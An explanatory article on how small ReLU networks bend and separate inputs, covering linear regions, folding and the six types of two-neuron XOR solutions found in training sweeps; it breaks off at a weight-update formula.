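# How small neural networks represent pairs of inputs: pre-activation geometry and nonlinear separation

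## What two neurons do to a pair of inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training gradually adjusts the numbers until the network's output fits a collection of examples. It is usually unclear how the trained numbers produce that output, and the research field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out.

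Very small networks are easier to study because people can draw them. If a network has two inputs and two neurons, each pair of inputs is a point in a plane, and each step of the calculation moves the point to a new place. A drawing can then show how two mixed groups of points become separated. Researchers have studied small networks this way for logical functions, comparing two numbers, and modular addition, and they want to know how much of what they found also applies to large networks.

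### Weights, pre-activations and the readout

Call the inputs x1 and x2. The two neurons sit between the inputs and the output, and for that reason the literature speaks of hidden neurons. The first one computes a weighted sum:

z1 = w11·x1 + w12·x2 + b1

The multipliers w11 and w12 are the neuron's weights, and the constant b1 is its bias. The sum z1 is its pre-activation. The second neuron has its own weights and bias and computes z2 from the same two inputs.

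Each neuron then applies a nonlinearity, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, so the first neuron's activation is h1 = max(0, z1). A neuron is active when its pre-activation is above zero. The graph of the ReLU is two straight pieces that meet at z = 0, in a bend called the kink. Finally, the network takes a weighted sum of the activations, y = a1·h1 + a2·h2 + c. Both this sum and the weights a1 and a2 are called the readout. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) use the same setup in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*.

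The ReLU can also be read as computer code: if z is at least 0, return z; otherwise, return 0 (Huybrechs, 2025, *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*). Both branches give 0 at z = 0, so the slope changes there but the output does not jump. The output of a larger ReLU network cannot jump either, whatever the network's size.

Suppose z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, z2 = x1 − x2, and the readout is y = h1 + h2. The input (1, 2) gives z1 = 2 and z2 = −1, so h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 2. The same input therefore appears at (1, 2) in the input plane, at (2, −1) in the pre-activation plane (axes z1 and z2), and at (2, 0) in the activation plane (axes h1 and h2). The three planes are easy to confuse because each is drawn as a two-dimensional plot of points.

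Each neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant, so the map from the input plane to the pre-activation plane is affine. It can rotate, stretch, shear, mirror and shift the plane, but it takes straight lines to straight lines and midpoints to midpoints. Any bending comes from the activation function, which is applied next. If one neuron's weights are a multiple of the other's, the map flattens the whole input plane onto a single line.

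### The ReLU, quadrant by quadrant

The two pre-activations have four combinations of signs, one for each quadrant of the pre-activation plane. In the first quadrant both are positive, and the ReLU leaves every point where it is. In the second, z1 is negative and z2 positive, so each point slides sideways onto the vertical axis. In the fourth quadrant the signs are the other way round, and points move straight up onto the horizontal axis. The third quadrant, where both are negative, collapses to the origin. Four inputs to the example network, one per quadrant, show all of this:

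| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations (z1, z2) | Quadrant | Activations (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | first | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | second | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | third | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (2, −1) | fourth | (2, 0) | 2 |

Every point ends up in the first quadrant or on its edges. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, compare the result to data thrown into the corner of a room, with one wall for each neuron.

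The collapse loses information. The input (0, 3) has pre-activations (2, −3), so it lands on (2, 0), the same point as the input (1, 2), and no later layer can separate them. All inputs with pre-activations in the third quadrant land on (0, 0). Merging inputs can be useful if the network should treat them alike, but otherwise the network can't produce the right output for all of them.

We can also describe the two neurons' effect in the input plane by applying the ReLU and then undoing the affine step. *Explicit Neural Network Classifiers for Non-Separable Data* (Ewald, 2025) does this in any number of dimensions. In the plane, the two neurons define a wedge. Inputs in the wedge stay where they are, inputs in the opposite wedge all move to the tip, and the remaining inputs move onto the wedge's edges. In the example, the tip is (½, ½), the only input at which both pre-activations are zero.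 The input (−1, 0) moves there, (1, 2) moves to (1½, 1½) on one edge, and (0, −1) moves to (1, 0) on the other.

### Activation boundaries and linear regions

The edges of the wedge lie on the lines where the neurons' pre-activations are zero. The first neuron's activation has its kink along the line x1 + x2 − 1 = 0, its activation boundary. The neuron is active on one side of this line and has zero activation on the other. The second neuron's boundary is the line x1 = x2. With three inputs, each boundary is a plane, and with more than three it is a hyperplane.

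The vector (w11, w12) is perpendicular to the neuron's boundary line and points to the active side, so the weights determine the line's direction. Changing the bias shifts the line without rotating it. The line's distance from the origin is |b1| / √(w11² + w12²), about 0.71 for the first neuron of the example. Doubling the weights and the bias leaves the line in place but makes the activation rise twice as steeply. An angle and a signed distance therefore specify where a boundary lies, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) records both for two-neuron networks trained on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is true.

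*GINN* (Darlow and Storkey, 2018) shows such lines as a network learns to predict whether a pixel is black or white from its two coordinates. Early in training, the first layer's boundaries mostly shifted in parallel, and they turned only later. The biases were therefore changing well before the weights changed much.

Two crossing boundaries cut the input plane into four pieces, one for each quadrant of the pre-activation plane. Within each piece, called a linear region, the same neurons are active throughout, so the network reduces to one affine function. Where both neurons of the example are active, the output is (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2), or 2·x1 − 1. Where only the first is active it is x1 + x2 − 1, where only the second is active it is x1 − x2, and where neither is active it is 0. Neighbouring formulas agree along the boundary between them. For example, 2·x1 − 1 and x1 + x2 − 1 are equal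 on the line x1 = x2. The graph of the output therefore has four flat facets that meet at creases along the boundaries.

A third neuron adds a third line. If it crosses the other two at different points, the crossings divide it into three segments. Each segment cuts an existing region in two, so the total rises from four to seven. Three neurons have eight combinations of active and inactive, so one combination never occurs. Pascanu and colleagues extend the argument to m lines, which make at most m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1 regions.

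### Why the bend is necessary

Suppose the network has to tell two classes of points apart. The classes are linearly separable if a straight line can divide them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) gives the equivalent condition that some weighted sum of the coordinates is smaller for every member of one class than for every member of the other. A readout with a threshold compares a weighted sum of the activations with that threshold, so it can classify every point correctly only if the classes are already linearly separable in the plane of activations.

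A hidden layer doesn't help without a nonlinearity. Without the ReLU, the output in the example is z1 + z2 = 2·x1 − 1 everywhere, which a single neuron could compute directly from the inputs. More generally, the pre-activations are Wx + b, and a second layer turns them into A(Wx + b) + c. This equals (AW)x + (Ab + c), which is a single layer. Repeating this step reduces any number of layers to one. An affine map also can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already, because any line that divides them in the pre-activation plane corresponds to a line that divides them in the input plane. Keup and Helias conclude that the weights and biases serve only to position the data so that the fixed bend of the nonlinearity falls in a useful place.

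Three points are enough to show how a ReLU can make two classes linearly separable. Let (0, 2) and (0, −1) belong to class B, and let their midpoint, (0, ½), belong to class A. No line can separate the classes, because the value of any weighted sum at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two B points. In the pre-activation plane of the example network, the B points are at (1, −2) and (−2, 1), and the A point is still halfway between them, at (−½, −½). The ReLU then maps the B points to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the A point to (0, 0), so the line h1 + h2 = ½ separates the classes.

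Ewald proves more generally that if all of class A lies in the wedge where both neurons are inactive, and all of class B lies outside it, then the classes are linearly separable after the ReLU. The ReLU maps every point of A to the origin, while each point of B keeps at least one positive activation. For a finite set of points, there is a smallest such activation, and the line where h1 + h2 equals half of it separates A from B.

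The wedge extends to infinity, so two neurons cannot separate one class from another that surrounds it. Ewald shows that three neurons can if some triangle contains all of the inner class and none of the outer one. Keup and Helias trained a network with three hidden neurons on a disc inside a ring and found that a decision plane correctly classified all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer one. The three boundaries form a rounded triangle, so the errors occur at its corners.

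The standard inseparable case, exclusive-or on the inputs 0 and 1, is smaller still. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) cites Minsky and Papert's 1969 work for the result that a network needs at least one hidden layer to compute it.

Separability is a fairly weak property because it requires no minimum gap between the classes. Hänni and colleagues point out that two features can each be linearly separable while their logical AND remains inseparable even after another layer of neurons.

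### A single neuron for AND, and two neurons for an absolute value

The AND of two yes/no inputs, written as 1 and 0, is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues compute it with one neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The input (0, 0) gives a pre-activation of −1, which the ReLU raises to 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a pre-activation of 0, at the ReLU's kink, and (1, 1) gives 1.

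AND is linearly separable, for example by the line x1 + x2 = 1½, so the ReLU is needed only to output the exact values. Any affine function f satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1), because the two diagonals of a square share a midpoint. For AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no affine function can match it, but the ReLU's single kink makes up the difference of 1. The neuron computes AND only for inputs of 0 and 1. Given (2, 0), it outputs 1, which makes no sense as an AND.

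The second example uses two neurons with opposite pre-activations, z and −z. Their outputs sum to ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. For z = 3 the outputs are 3 and 0, and for z = −2 they are 0 and 2. Both neurons have the same activation boundary but are active on opposite sides of it.

In the pre-activation plane, every input to this pair lies on the diagonal through the second and fourth quadrants, because z2 = −z1. The ReLU moves one half of the diagonal onto the vertical axis and the other half onto the horizontal axis, so the straight line becomes an L with its corner at the origin. Different values of z still have different places on the L. Suppose z = −1 and z = 1 belong to one class and z = 0 to the other. No threshold on z can separate the classes, but in the plane of activations the three points sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a straight line can separate the origin from the other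 two. The data fill only one dimension of the pre-activation plane, and the ReLU bends them into the other. Keup and Helias see this as the main way networks create separability. The readout h1 + h2 then lays the two arms of the L on top of each other, so that z and −z become the same number.

With the readout h1 − h2, the same two neurons give ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The kinks cancel, so the output is a straight line even though the active neuron changes at zero. Counting combinations of active neurons can therefore overstate the number of linear pieces in the output. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) handles such cases by defining a linear region as a maximal connected set on which the function is affine, regardless of which neurons are active.

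The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a separate absolute-value circuit as using two ReLUs per input, one for each sign. Trained networks can share neurons between circuits when features outnumber dimensions.

### Folding in deeper networks

Theorists used folds and linear regions to study deep networks (those with several hidden layers) well before anyone applied these ideas to interpretability. Pascanu and colleagues used four neurons, in two opposite pairs, to compute |x1| and |x2|, which folds the input plane along both axes. The points (3, 2), (−3, 2), (3, −2) and (−3, −2) all map to (3, 2), so the next layer computes the same thing for all four. A boundary that this layer draws across the folded plane therefore appears four times in the input plane, like a cut made through folded paper and then opened out. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep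 Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes every hidden layer as a fold of this general kind, though the creases need not follow the axes and the fold need not preserve lengths.

Huybrechs uses repeated folding to approximate x² efficiently for x between 0 and 1. The first fold has its crease at ½ and lays the upper half of the interval over the lower half. Later folds have creases at ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the network adds a piecewise linear correction at each fold. The number 0.8 goes to 0.2 at the first fold, stays there at the second because it is already below ¼, and goes to 0.05 at the third. The error is exactly the square of the final position, here 0.0025, so three folds give 0.6375 for a true value of 0.64. After L folds the error is at most 2 to the power −2L, and the number of straight pieces in the approximation grows exponentially with L.

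Regions do not multiply this way in a single layer. With two inputs, eight neurons in one layer can make at most 37 linear regions. Pascanu and colleagues showed that the same eight neurons in two layers of four can make at least 44, and that twelve neurons can make at least 176 in three layers, compared with at most 79 in one. By a later, stronger bound from Montúfar and colleagues, two layers of eight neurons each can make at least 592 regions, while sixteen neurons in one layer can make at most 137.

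Depth also changes the shape of the boundaries. A second-layer neuron receives activations that have kinks along the first-layer lines, so its boundary in the input plane bends wherever it crosses one of those lines. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw an example with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The second-layer boundary passes through six of the seven first-layer regions and closes into a ring.

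Researchers use "fold" in different senses. In *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) follow a straight path between two inputs and count the neurons whose on/off state differs from their state at the start. In a network with one hidden layer, the path crosses each neuron's boundary at most once, so the count never falls. Boundaries in deeper layers can bend, so the path can cross one twice and the count can fall. They call only such a fall folding, so it requires at least two hidden layers, and the pair of neurons that computes |z| does not qualify. Keup and Helias would count that pair as the simplest case of folding. Their sense is more useful for two neurons in one layer because it describes what happens to the data rather than the order in which neurons switch.

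Networks can fold, but training does not necessarily make them do so. Keup and Helias looked for evidence of folding in networks that classify poker hands, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They reasoned that if a neuron's kink exposes an inner class, the pre-activations of the outer class should fall on either side of zero, leaving a dip in their distribution near zero. Training did produce these dips, which were larger than those in random layers, and silencing ten neurons with large dips reduced accuracy much more than silencing ten with small ones. This is decent evidence for one task. Their comparison with the fold-and-cut theorem, by which one straight cut can separate any shapes drawn on a suitably folded sheet of paper, is so far only an analogy.

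The region counts need similar care because they are maximums for well-chosen weights. Pascanu and colleagues also note that the pieces of a deep network are not independent, because they share parameters. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) found that clustering a trained network's regions can preserve its accuracy, so many of the distinctions between regions may not matter.

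Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, applied these regions to interpretability. Many interpretability researchers describe what a network represents by directions in activation space, and treat length along a direction only as strength. But scaling can also change the direction when it crosses a kink. In the example network, the input (0.4, 0.2) gives activations (0, 0.2). Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.4) gives (0.2, 0.4), which points in a different direction because the first neuron has become active. Black and colleagues saw the effect in an image classifier, which labelled a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up the hidden activations for that picture. They propose interpreting directions separately within each region, and say their argument extends to smooth nonlinearities such as the GELU, for which the regions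 have soft edges.

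## Exclusive-or with two neurons

If each input of exclusive-or (XOR) is −1 or 1, the four possible pairs are the corners of a square. XOR is true at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on one diagonal, and false at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on the other.

### Why no line separates the corners

The square's two diagonals have the same midpoint, (0, 0), so every affine function f has the same average, f(0, 0), over the true corners as over the false ones. If a line separated the classes, some affine function would be positive at both true corners and negative at both false ones. Its two averages would then have opposite signs, but they must be equal. The same argument works for inputs of 0 and 1, where the midpoint is (½, ½).

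A linear classifier can get at most three of the four XOR corners right, an accuracy of 75%. For example, x1 − x2 − 1 is positive only at (1, −1), so a threshold at zero misclassifies only (−1, 1). If a linear model outputs probabilities, the best solution under the usual training objective gives every corner a probability of ½.

The proof still works when the midpoints differ, as long as the segment joining one class's two points crosses the segment joining the other's. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) uses a distorted version called the flattened XOR, with one class at (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) and the other at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). These segments have different midpoints but cross at (3/7, 3/7), where an affine function that separated the classes would have to be both positive and negative.

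Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that XOR needs a hidden layer. They also noted that no rule for training such a layer was as dependable as the one for single neurons. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985; published as a book chapter in 1986) described backpropagation, a method for calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error, and used XOR as the first test.

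Adding a third coordinate can make the classes linearly separable. Rumelhart and colleagues write the inputs as 0 and 1 and add a third input, x3, that is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1. The four points become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and x1 + x2 − 2·x3 is 1 where exclusive-or is true and 0 where it is false. A network can compute this with a single hidden neuron that produces x3, provided that x1 and x2 also connect directly to the output.

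Without those direct connections, one ReLU neuron is not enough for XOR. The output, a·ReLU(z) + c, is monotonic in z, so a threshold on it again divides the input plane along a straight line. The smallest ordinary ReLU network for XOR therefore has two hidden neurons.

### A thousand training runs

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 of these two-neuron networks for *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (September 2026), to provide examples for a theory of how networks can compute the same function with different internal geometry. The results are also a useful survey of how small networks solve XOR.

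Each network's output y is a logit, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns into a probability. The network classifies an input as true when the logit is positive. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Each weight and bias started at a random value between about −0.71 and 0.71. Training used the Adam optimiser, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Theiss and colleagues counted a run as converged if its loss fell below 10⁻¹², and 296 of the 1,000 runs converged.

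The converged networks were compared by the angle and signed distance of each neuron's boundary, along with each neuron's effective readout weight. The effective weight is needed because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its readout weight leaves the output unchanged. The comparison also ignored the order of the two neurons. A clustering algorithm then sorted the networks into six groups.

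The six types are easiest to write with two new coordinates, one for each diagonal:

u = (x2 − x1)/√2 and v = (x1 + x2)/√2

| Type | Networks | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2 |
| 2 | 83 | ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1/√2 |
| 3 | 25 | 2·ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−u + √2) + 1/√2 |
| 4 | 34 | ReLU(v + √2) − 2·ReLU(v) − 1/√2 |
| 5 | 88 | −ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) + 1/√2 |
| 6 | 34 | ReLU(−v + √2) − 2·ReLU(−v) − 1/√2 |

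Types 1 to 3 use only u, and Theiss and colleagues call them the diagonal family. Types 4 to 6 use only v and form the anti-diagonal family. The two families are similar in size, with 140 and 156 networks. Types 2 and 5, in which both boundaries pass through the origin, account for 171 of the 296 networks.

The formulas are representatives, scaled so that each neuron's weight vector has length 1. Each gives the true corners a logit of 1/√2, about 0.71, and the false corners −1/√2. The trained networks had much larger logits. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the loss can always fall further if the logits grow, and a loss of 10⁻¹² requires logits of about ±28. Apart from scale, the trained networks closely match the representatives. Of the 592 neurons in the converged networks, 19 had a boundary at an unusual distance from the origin and 2 had one at an unusual angle.

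Theiss and colleagues don't claim that the six types are exhaustive. Another optimiser, learning rate or starting distribution might produce others.

### From a square to three points on a line

In all six types, the weight vectors of the two neurons point in the same or opposite directions. Both pre-activations therefore depend on the input through a single number, u or v, and the first step of the computation flattens the square onto a line.

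The coordinate u measures position along the diagonal that joins the true corners. It is −√2 at (1, −1) and √2 at (−1, 1). The false corners have x1 = x2, so u is 0 at both. The four corners therefore occupy only three positions along u, in the order true, false, true. For v, the false corners are at −√2 and √2, and both true corners are at 0.

This merger is harmless because the two corners have the same target output. The classes are still not linearly separable, since an affine map can't make inseparable classes separable. The resulting points are arranged as in the earlier three-point example, with one class at the midpoint between the other class's two points, so the ReLU is still needed to separate them.

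Flattening isn't compulsory either. Take a network with

z1 = x1 − 2·x2 − 2 and z2 = −2·x1 + x2 − 2

The weight vectors (1, −2) and (−2, 1) are not parallel, so the four corners stay distinct in the pre-activation plane, at (1, −5), (−5, 1), (−3, −3) and (−1, −1). Each neuron is active at a different true corner and at neither false corner. The ReLU therefore maps the true corners to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both false corners to the origin, so the sign of h1 + h2 − ½ classifies all four correctly. This solution belongs to none of the six types.

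However, this solution is inefficient, because each weight vector has length √5 but produces an activation of only 1. If a neuron with weights of this length must be active at (1, −1) and inactive at both false corners, its activation at (1, −1) is at most w11 − w12 − |w11 + w12|. This bound is largest when w12 = −w11. The weights then point along the diagonal, and the activation is √10, about 3.16. Turning toward the diagonal therefore gives larger logits without longer weights. Since larger logits lower the loss, this is a plausible reason why training ends with diagonal weights, although it doesn't show how the weights turn.

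### Two neurons that face opposite ways

Type 2 is the absolute-value pair from the previous section, applied to u. The first neuron has weights (−1/√2, 1/√2) and no bias, so z1 = u. The second has the opposite weights, so z2 = −u. Type 1 has the same first neuron, but its second neuron has the same weights as the first and a bias of √2, so z2 = u + √2. The table lists the values in both networks for each of the four corners.

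| Input | XOR | u | Type 2: (z1, z2) → (h1, h2) | Type 1: (z1, z2) → (h1, h2) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | true | √2 | (√2, −√2) → (√2, 0) | (√2, 2√2) → (√2, 2√2) | 1/√2 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | false | 0 | (0, 0) → (0, 0) | (0, √2) → (0, √2) | −1/√2 |
| (1, −1) | true | −√2 | (−√2, √2) → (0, √2) | (−√2, 0) → (0, 0) | 1/√2 |

In type 2, the ReLU bends the diagonal z2 = −z1 into an L, as before. The true points move from (√2, −√2) to (√2, 0) and from (−√2, √2) to (0, √2), while the false point stays at the origin. The line h1 + h2 = 1/√2 then separates the classes.

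The readout is h1 + h2 − 1/√2. At either true corner, one activation is √2 and the other is 0, so the logit is √2 − 1/√2 = 1/√2. At the false corners, both activations are 0, so the logit is −1/√2.

In the input plane, the neurons' shared boundary is the line x1 = x2, which passes through the two false corners. The logit is |u| − 1/√2, so its graph is a valley with its floor along that line. The network classifies an input as true when |x2 − x1| is greater than 1. Type 5 uses the same kind of pair on v, but with negative readout weights, so the graph of its logit is a ridge along the other diagonal. It classifies an input as true when |x1 + x2| is less than 1.

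### Two neurons that face the same way

The pre-activations of type 1 also lie on a straight line, z2 = z1 + √2, but only one of the three points has a negative coordinate. That point, (−√2, 0), comes from the corner (1, −1). The ReLU moves it to the origin and leaves the other two points unchanged.

Before the move, the false point (0, √2) was halfway between the true points. After it, the true points are at (0, 0) and (√2, 2√2), on the line h2 = 2·h1. The false point is now to one side of this line, so this one move makes the classes separable by a parallel line. The readout is 2·h1 − h2 + 1/√2. On the line h2 = 2·h1, the first two terms cancel, so both true corners get a logit of 1/√2. At the false corners, h1 = 0 and h2 = √2, so the logit is −√2 + 1/√2 = −1/√2.

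The two neurons have different jobs here. The second neuron's pre-activation is never negative at any of the corners, so the ReLU doesn't change it, and the neuron simply carries u + √2 to the readout. All of the bending comes from the first neuron. If we put h2 = u + √2 into the readout, the logit becomes

2·ReLU(u) − u − 1/√2 = |u| − 1/√2

because 2·ReLU(u) − u is u for positive u and −u for negative u. This is exactly the output of type 2. The two types agree wherever u is at least −√2, which includes the whole square. They part ways beyond the corner (1, −1), where the second neuron switches off. At the input (3, −3), for example, type 2 gives a logit of about 3.54, while type 1 stays at 0.71.

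Each diagonal has three types because two neurons can produce |u| in three ways. The output must slope down to the left of zero and up to the right. In type 2, each neuron provides one of these slopes. In the other two types, one neuron provides a constant slope across all the data, and the other changes the slope on the right (type 1) or on the left (type 3). The anti-diagonal family has the same three types with the slopes reversed.

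In the sweep, training nearly always placed the carrying neuron's kink at a corner. The kink could also lie further out, with a different constant c to compensate.

The two families compute different functions inside the square. At the centre, types 1 to 3 give a logit of −0.71, which classifies the point as false, while types 4 to 6 give 0.71, which classifies it as true. Neither answer is wrong, because XOR is defined only at the corners.

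Types within a family differ in the distance between the classes. In the plane of activations, the false point of type 2 is 1 unit from the line segment between the true points. For type 1, the distance is about 0.63, and the readout needs larger weights to produce the same logits (2 and −1 rather than 1 and 1). These differences may help explain why types 2 and 5 were more common, but the counts alone are not enough to tell.

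### The textbook solution

Textbooks usually present a different-looking network. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take theirs from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The inputs are 0 and 1, and the network is

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

The input (0, 0) has pre-activations (0, −1), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0), so y = 0. Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) have pre-activations (1, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so y = 1. The input (1, 1) has pre-activations (2, 1), which are also unchanged, so y = 2 − 2 = 0. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the two true inputs merge at (1, 0), which makes them easy to separate from the false ones.

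This is type 4 in different units. To convert an input from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, double it and subtract 1. In the new units, v = √2·(x1 + x2 − 1), where x1 and x2 are still the old inputs. Rearranging gives x1 + x2 − 1 = v/√2 and x1 + x2 = (v + √2)/√2. The activations are therefore

h1 = ReLU(v + √2)/√2 and h2 = ReLU(v)/√2

These are the two neurons of type 4, each divided by √2. The boundaries and the ratio of the readout weights, 1 to −2, are the same. The type 4 logit is √2·(y − ½), so an output of 0 becomes −1/√2 and an output of 1 becomes 1/√2.

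The textbook network is closely related to the 1985 network with one hidden neuron. On inputs of 0 and 1, the sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 passes it unchanged to the readout, and h2 is the AND neuron from the previous section. The output is the sum of the inputs minus twice their AND. The network of Rumelhart and colleagues uses the same formula, but it sends the sum to the output through direct connections instead of through h1.

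They trained a network of that kind, with one hidden sigmoid neuron and direct connections, and it reached a mirror-image solution after 558 passes through the four inputs. The hidden neuron was on only when both inputs were off, and then it turned the output off. The direct connections turned the output off when both inputs were on. This network uses the same plan as type 6, again with direct connections in place of the carrying neuron.

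Type 4, the textbook solution, accounted for only 34 of the 296 converged networks. The absolute-value solution was five times as common.

### Why training often fails

The other 704 networks in the sweep had enough neurons to compute XOR but never reached the required loss. Theiss and colleagues sorted only the converged runs into types, so their classification does not explain why the others failed.

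Some of the failures follow from the starting weights. If a neuron is inactive at all four corners, small changes to its weights and bias have no effect on the output. Its activation is always zero, so its readout weight has no effect either. Gradient descent changes a parameter only when a small change would affect the loss, so the neuron never changes. The network is left with one working neuron, which can get at most three corners right.

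A neuron is dead when its bias is below −(|w1| + |w2|), where w1 and w2 are its two weights. Under the sweep's starting distribution, each neuron has a 1/12 chance of starting dead, so about 16% of two-neuron networks start with at least one dead neuron. That would be roughly 160 of the 1,000 runs, so most of the failures must arise during training.

Świrszcz and colleagues describe a more general trap. They call an input a blind spot if every neuron in a layer is inactive there, because the error on that input can't change the layer's weights. Suppose that both neurons are active at (1, −1) and nowhere else. The other three corners all get the same output, c, although one is true and two are false. The loss is lowest, at about 0.48, when c gives each of these three a probability of ⅓ of being true. The network then misclassifies only (−1, 1), but the error there can't change either neuron's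 weights to make it active at that corner.

They also prove that the extreme case, in which every neuron in some layer is inactive on all of the data, is always a local minimum, a setting from which no small change reduces the loss. The output is constant and the layer can't recover. In other small examples, with one input and a numerical target, they found local minima without blind spots. Every data point had an active neuron, but the neurons were badly distributed across the input range, and gradient descent could not move one from the part that had too many to the part that had too few.

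Świrszcz and colleagues also measured how often training succeeds on XOR, for networks with two to seven hidden neurons:

| Hidden neurons | ReLU, Adam | ReLU, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 23% | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 52% | 47% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 68% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 91% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
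| 7 | 97% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The 28% success rate for two ReLU neurons trained with Adam is close to the 29.6% that Theiss and colleagues found ten years later, so the low rate is unlikely to be specific to one piece of software.

Sigmoid neurons do much better. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve whose slope gets small at the ends but never reaches zero, so a neuron can't die outright. But the advantage depends on the data. On the flattened XOR, no network with two or three sigmoid neurons succeeded with Adam, while plain gradient descent succeeded in 62% of runs with two neurons and in all runs with three. Two ReLU neurons succeeded in 7% of runs with Adam and 16% with gradient descent. Świrszcz and colleagues noticed that the failed networks were almost linear near the data points. They suggest that most of the points fell in the same linear region, where the network can only fit them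 with a single affine function.

### Stuck sigmoid networks

The early reports were more encouraging. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice. Some of their networks had one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, while others had two hidden neurons and no direct connections. Both failures occurred in networks with two hidden neurons and ended in the same local minimum.

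The stuck network gave the right answers for (0, 0) and (1, 0) but an output of 0.5 for both (0, 1) and (1, 1). Turning on the second input turned on both hidden neurons, whatever the first input was. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) therefore had nearly the same activations, although exclusive-or is true for the first and false for the second. This is the harmful kind of merger, and 0.5 is the best compromise between the two correct outputs. After 6,587 presentations of each input, further training only made the weights larger. A learning rate of 0.5 or more, at least twice the rate in the failed runs, got the network out of this minimum.

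They concluded that such minima are quite rare but admitted that they did not know the frequency. The success rates of 79% and 90% in the 2016 experiments suggest that failures with two sigmoid neurons are not that rare, at least with other starting weights and settings.

In another, informal experiment with two hidden sigmoid neurons, training did far worse, repeatedly ending at 75% accuracy even after the experimenters adjusted the learning rate and other settings. When they then ran the training 100 times, the most common result was a network in which both hidden neurons computed NOR, which is true when both inputs are false, and the output neuron computed the NOR of their results. The whole network therefore computed OR, which agrees with XOR on every input except (1, 1), hence the 75% accuracy. OR is linearly separable, so a single neuron could have computed it.

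Adding a third hidden neuron brought the accuracy to 100% on the first attempt. The experimenters then deleted one of the three neurons, and the network still classified all four inputs correctly. In 20 further runs with three neurons, about 70% of the networks had a neuron they could delete this way. In at least one of the others, two neurons computed the same function and each supplied half of the total. Deleting one of them broke the network, and doubling the other's readout weight repaired it. The experimenters guessed that the spare neuron gives training a way around obstacles that would stop a smaller network. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the runs were few and small and the experimenters thought their code might have a bug.

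The wider experiments support the idea that extra neurons generally make a solution easier to find. In the 2016 table, a third neuron nearly doubles the success rate for ReLU networks, although two are enough to represent XOR. Extra neurons also speed up learning. Rumelhart and colleagues report that the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden neurons to about 120 with 32.

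Theory partly explains the role of width. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of the Difficulty in Learning with Feedforward Neural Networks*, a 2016 analysis, finds that XOR networks with two hidden neurons can have local minima, and that networks with three still have bad ones. Under suitable conditions, these disappear when the network has as many hidden neurons as training examples, which is four for XOR. This fits the sigmoid networks in the table, none of which failed with four or more neurons, but not the ReLU networks, about 30% of which still failed with four.

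Spare neurons can also become disconnected during training. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) examines XOR networks trained with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Some minima have weights of about 10⁻¹⁰ or less, which effectively disconnects the neurons concerned. At certain penalty strengths, a network with more hidden neurons than it needs has a minimum where only the number it needs stay connected.

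## How training turns neurons toward useful directions

The exclusive-or networks started with random weights, but after training, the weight vectors in all six types lie along a diagonal of the square. Gradient descent turned the vectors to these directions in many small steps, and one formula describes each step.

### Which inputs move a neuron's weights

For a training example with input x, gradient descent changes a neuron's weight vector by

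Δw = η · a · (t − p) · f′(z) · x

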